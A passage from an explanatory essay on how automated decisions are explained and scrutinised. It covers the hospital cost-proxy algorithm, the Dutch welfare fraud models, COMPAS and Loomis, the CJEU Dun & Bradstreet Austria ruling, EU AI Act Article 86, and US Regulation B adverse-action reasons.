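| Chronic conditions | 5 | 5 |
| Last year's spending | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Predicted cost | $11,000 | $8,000 |
| SHAP value for conditions | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| SHAP value for spending | +$4,000 | +$1,000 |
| Extra care | yes | no |

Both explanations describe the learned rule exactly. In Patient B's explanation, her illnesses and her past care both raised her score, which sounds like an assessment of her health. If the hospital displayed the score without a dollar sign, the explanation would not show that it was a forecast of cost. As with the lender's postcode rule, a different target could have led to the same formula, since past spending is also a clue to illness.

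A counterfactual explanation would give a stronger hint by stating that Patient B would have qualified if she had spent $4,000 more last year. Her doctor might then ask why spending should matter. But the doctor could not tell from her case alone whether she spent less because she needed less care or because she had trouble getting it, or whether black patients were more often in her position. Obermeyer and colleagues found that they were by comparing the health of many patients with the same score, using information about illness that no explanation of the score contains.

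Cost looked like a good stand-in for health on some measures of accuracy, so an ordinary performance report might not have revealed the problem either. A reader could have learned from the documentation that the target was cost, but not how badly cost measured the needs of black patients.

### Welfare models that outsiders could examine

Some investigators have obtained the model itself and been free to publish what they found. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used machine learning to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED reported that they had obtained the model and its training data. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, family circumstances and Dutch language skills, and passed them through hundreds of decision trees.

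The model had too many trees for anyone to understand by reading them, but the reporters could run it on people with different characteristics. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking limited Dutch could raise a person's score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query in place of attribution scores, and it doesn't require an assumption like the one about COMPAS's lowest scores.

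The training data also showed that the model was trained to predict the outcomes of the city's past investigations. These outcomes may be a poor measure of fraud. If investigators recorded honest mistakes and deliberate deception in the same way, the model would learn to look for both. Examining the model could not show whether they did, because it contains no record of how investigators reached their findings.

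Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system, called Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an account of the trial, based on access to versions of the model and the city's test results. The city had chosen a type of model that people can read. The model used 15 inputs and left out nationality, sex and age.

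The first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training cases, which largely removed this gap in tests. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city then abandoned it. The developers could read the learned rule throughout, but they needed results from new applicants to discover which groups it would wrongly flag more often.

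### What each kind of access made possible

The cases differ in what investigators had and what they could conclude from it:

| Investigation | Access | What it could establish | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica on COMPAS | Scores, public criminal records, later arrests | How often the scores were wrong for each group | Which facts produced the scores |
| Rudin and colleagues on COMPAS | Much the same records, plus a published formula | That the lowest scores do not fall on the straight line the formula implies | The real age curve and the effect of the missing items |
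| New York parole lawsuit | The COMPAS models and the data behind them, under court order | Potentially the exact formula, for a few lawyers and experts | Everything, as far as the public is concerned |
| Obermeyer and colleagues on the hospital algorithm | Scores, inputs, the target, later costs and health | How far the target departed from the stated objective, and the effect of changing it | Which measure of health the target should use |
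| Journalists on Rotterdam | The model and its training data | How the score responded to a person's characteristics | Whether past findings of fraud were sound |
| Journalists on Amsterdam | Versions of the model, test results, pilot results | How the mistakes changed between testing and use | Whether another version would have worked |

The model is the best source for the rule it learned, but not for everything else. Obermeyer and colleagues explained the hospital algorithm's main fault without interpreting its internal calculations, because they had a measure of health separate from the target. Someone with only the algorithm's weights could have calculated every patient's score without noticing that the sickest patients were being overlooked.

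Documents are useful mainly when investigators can check them against other evidence. Northpointe's guide supplied the formula that made the lower-edge method possible, and without the guide, researchers would have had little idea which features of the plot to examine. The scores then gave them reason to doubt the formula, which a reader with only the guide would have accepted.

Publishing a reconstruction also lets others check it. Rudin and colleagues could criticise ProPublica's regression because ProPublica had released its data and code. They also described their own method, so Northpointe could point out that they had confused charges with arrests. Under the New York order, an expert's account of the real formula would get no such public scrutiny, even if it were correct.

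## Reasons the law requires for automated decisions

Few people refused by an automated system can get a newsroom or a statistician to reconstruct how it works. They rely on what the organisation tells them, and in some places the law sets a minimum for what it must say. Disputes over these duties also show what organisations provide when someone insists on a reason.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

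*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose after a mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator did so because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The customer, whom the judgment calls CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.

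The company had told CK her score and said it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy protected everything else. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this explanation was insufficient, and the ruling became final. The company disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the company had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision.

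The Vienna court that heard CK's challenge noticed that the explanation did not fit the refusal. The score the company had sent her indicated very good credit standing, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" may have accurately described some calculation, but apparently not the one used to refuse her the contract.

This mistake was unusually easy to spot. If the company had sent a poor score with the same sentence about equal weighting, the explanation would have matched the outcome, and CK would have had no reason to doubt it.

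The court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. CK could have used these to recalculate her score. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had disclosed the real rule. The Vienna court worried that without such a check any company could give false information, and it asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

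### The procedure actually applied

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. One is a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data to reach an automated decision. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company cannot use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

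The Court also said that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed account of every step is an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment of CK differed from the score the company had sent her, the company would have to explain why.

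This duty concerns the rule the system learned. The hypothetical lender would have to tell a refused applicant that it used her postcode, and could not just say that it aims to lend efficiently. But a concise explanation leaves out most of the rule, and the lender could still choose which counterfactual explanation to give her.

The GDPR separately entitles people to know the purposes for which an organisation processes their data, which includes the stated objective. The judgment does not discuss the quantity a system was trained to predict, though a court could treat this optimised target as one of the "principles" a company applied.

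The Court did not adopt the expert's list either. CK is entitled to see her own data and the credit profile that led to the refusal, but the ruling does not guarantee her access to the other people's scores that would have let her test the company's account. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the Court does not decide the dispute itself. The Court left the Vienna court to settle what CK should receive.

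The Court did give judges and regulators a way to check explanations when companies claim secrecy. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge could then compare the company's explanation with its formula, though probably only with an expert's help, as in Vienna.

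### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Many organisations have an employee approve what their software recommends, which can take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), is meant to cover more of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide them, even if another company built it.

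Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms, but it is unclear when a refused applicant can first rely on Article 86. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. A week earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services to 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

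The Omnibus text on EUR-Lex does not change Article 86's start date, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But it postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A lender could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under the article until December 2027.

Some lenders may not owe an explanation even after December 2027. The Act exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before that date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as a grace period that lasts as long as the design stays the same. The exemption's wording refers to the whole regulation, so it seems to cover Article 86. If courts read it that way, a private lender could avoid the duty to explain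 by keeping its old model. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

Article 86 may also require less than the GDPR does. The hypothetical lender could say that its system estimated a 13% chance of default, its cut-off is 10%, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal. This would describe the system's role without revealing anything about the rule it learned. Courts will have to decide whether the "main elements" of a decision include the facts that produced the 13% estimate.

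Annex IV of the Act, however, requires developers of high-risk systems to document, among other things, what the system "is designed to optimise for". A record of this kind revealed the fault in the American hospital algorithm, which predicted cost instead of illness. But the documentation is for regulators, and Article 86 gives a refused applicant no right to see it.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

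American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before they used machine learning. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes the rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, marital status and other protected characteristics. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, including the principal ones. A general description of the lender's policies, such as "we lend efficiently", is not enough.

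The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason. These requirements, like the European ruling, concern the rule the model learned. They do not require the lender to disclose what the model was trained to predict.

The required reasons also leave out much of the rule, because a lender need not explain how a factor affected the application. Under the peaked income rule used earlier, an applicant earning £35,000 scores lower than one earning £30,000. If the lender refused her and gave "income" as the reason, the notice would be accurate, but she would almost certainly conclude that she earned too little.

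Regulation B also accepts various methods of choosing the principal reasons. One official example picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Another compares her with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 65:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
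|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Credit history | 20 | 32 | 34 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 42 | 77 | 66 |

Her biggest shortfall is 20 points for length of employment under the first method and 14 points for credit history under the second. If the lender gives only one reason, it can choose which of these she hears. Lenders usually give several, but a real model may use dozens of factors, and according to official guidance, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The choice of method can therefore determine which factors appear on the notice.

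The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's view of complex models has changed with its leadership. O'Shaughnessy reports that during the first Trump administration it described Regulation B as flexible enough for AI. In May 2022, under President Biden, it said in Circular 2022-03 that lenders could not excuse non-compliance by calling their technology too complicated or opaque to understand, and it warned that explanations based on approximations of a model might not be accurate enough. That warning casts doubt on surrogate models such as LIME's, but some analysts think many post-hoc methods can comply.

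A circular is a policy statement, and a new director can withdraw one without changing the regulation. The requirement for specific and accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and its official commentary, so it does not depend on the circular.

The duty to explain may influence lenders before they refuse anyone. In 1976 the US Senate argued that having to explain decisions would discourage lenders from discriminating. An officer at one lender said similarly that the duty makes developers ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world which variables they rely on. That would be a benefit even if individual notices were poor explanations. But the officer had an interest in defending the industry's practice, and some analysts argue that the notices rarely help consumers.

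### A sentence based on a secret score

American criminal courts have accepted less explanation of automated scores. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, though he denied taking part in the shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the developer kept its method secret.

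In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument. It reasoned that he had received a report listing the questions and answers behind his assessment and could check whether they were correct. The court did not require the developer to reveal how it weighed them.

The court barred judges from relying on COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required reports containing the scores to warn that the developer has not disclosed how it weighs the factors. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

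Loomis therefore found out the tool's stated purpose and some of its inputs, but not the rule it had learned. He could correct a wrong answer on the form but, like Glenn Rodríguez in his parole case, could not tell whether the correction would change his score. The judgment fits Coglianese and Lehr's prediction that American courts would accept a high-level explanation.

Some legislators have asked for more. O'Shaughnessy describes an Idaho law, H118, that imposes broad transparency requirements on the models and data behind pretrial risk assessments.

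### When the explainer has something to lose

These legal duties are all weakened because the organisation whose decision is in dispute writes the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes post-hoc methods unsuitable for meeting the duties.

They distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, and so does a company helping doctors use its software. But when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank benefits from one she cannot contest.

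That conflict matters more if a decision has no single correct explanation for an examiner to compare with the bank's. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for an output. It has many mathematical properties, and each explanation method reports a different one. The organisation can choose the method, its settings, the model to be explained and the group the applicant is compared with. Several combinations may be defensible, so it can pick the one it prefers.

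Examples from standard public datasets show that a single prediction can have different explanations. Four explanation methods gave clearly different accounts of one model's prediction about one person's income. On German credit records with 20 features per person, a typical black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.

Other researchers have shown that organisations can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Bordt and colleagues' argument does not depend on this, because an organisation can get a convenient answer by choosing among ordinary methods.

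They add that trust in human explanations depends on repeated dealings. An expert who often has to explain decisions to the same people has a reason to be accurate, because those people may eventually catch a false explanation. A refused loan applicant typically receives one letter and never deals with the lender again.

The argument is persuasive about explanations that only list important factors, because "important" can mean many things. It is weaker for counterfactuals. The lender can choose which true counterfactual to give, but anyone who can query the model can expose a false one. CK's case also shows that a bad explanation can be useful, because the company had committed itself to a particular score and weighting, which the Vienna court could compare with the refusal.

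### Ways to limit the choice

Lawmakers could prescribe the procedure, fixing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group before anyone applies. In the three-factor example above, this would settle whether the applicant is told about her employment or her credit history. The procedure would still need to produce useful reasons. The Wells Fargo procedure that Shanklin and colleagues analysed is precise, yet it could leave out the factor whose correction would have helped the applicant most.

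Bordt and colleagues object that a fixed method still leaves the organisation free to choose its model. On records of diabetes patients, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where their predictions matched. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. This is a smaller problem than the choice of method, because a lender that selects a model for its convenient explanations also has to make its decisions with that model, so each explanation would at least describe the rule the lender applied.

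A second approach is to give courts and regulators access to the system. The European ruling does this when a company claims trade secrecy. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, order companies to explain their systems and provide access to them. The Office can inspect premises, and companies that supply misleading information face fines. These powers mainly cover systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and AI in very large online platforms. Other supervisors would normally continue to oversee a bank's credit model.

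Regulators with access to a system can examine every level that an explanation letter leaves out, because they can inspect the model and read the documents that record the target. But Bordt and colleagues warn that even an examiner with the source code and training data could not single out one explanation of a decision as correct. Examining a system that a large team built also takes staff and money that a regulator may not have.

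Bordt and colleagues therefore recommend that examiners test the system directly. An examiner who can submit invented cases, as the Rotterdam reporters could, can look for discrimination without relying on the organisation's explanations. She should choose the tests and the data herself. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations are useless to an examiner who can query the system, but say researchers still need to establish which legal requirements such queries can check.

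Independent testing is the best of these remedies for finding out how a system treats groups, but it helps individuals less. If testing showed that the invented lender's model marks down certain postcodes, a refused applicant still would not know whether the cause was her postcode, her debts or an error in her file. She would need an explanation of her own case and some reason to believe it.

A regulator could test whether the explanations given to applicants are accurate. Suppose the law required every refusal letter to state a change that would have reversed the decision. An examiner could take a random sample of 200 letters, make the stated change to each application, and run the system again. If a letter said another £6,000 of income would have been enough, it would fail the test if the system still refused the applicant with that income added. The lender would not know in advance which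 letters the examiner would pick, so it would have a reason to make all of them accurate. It could still choose which true change to mention, unless the law specified that too.
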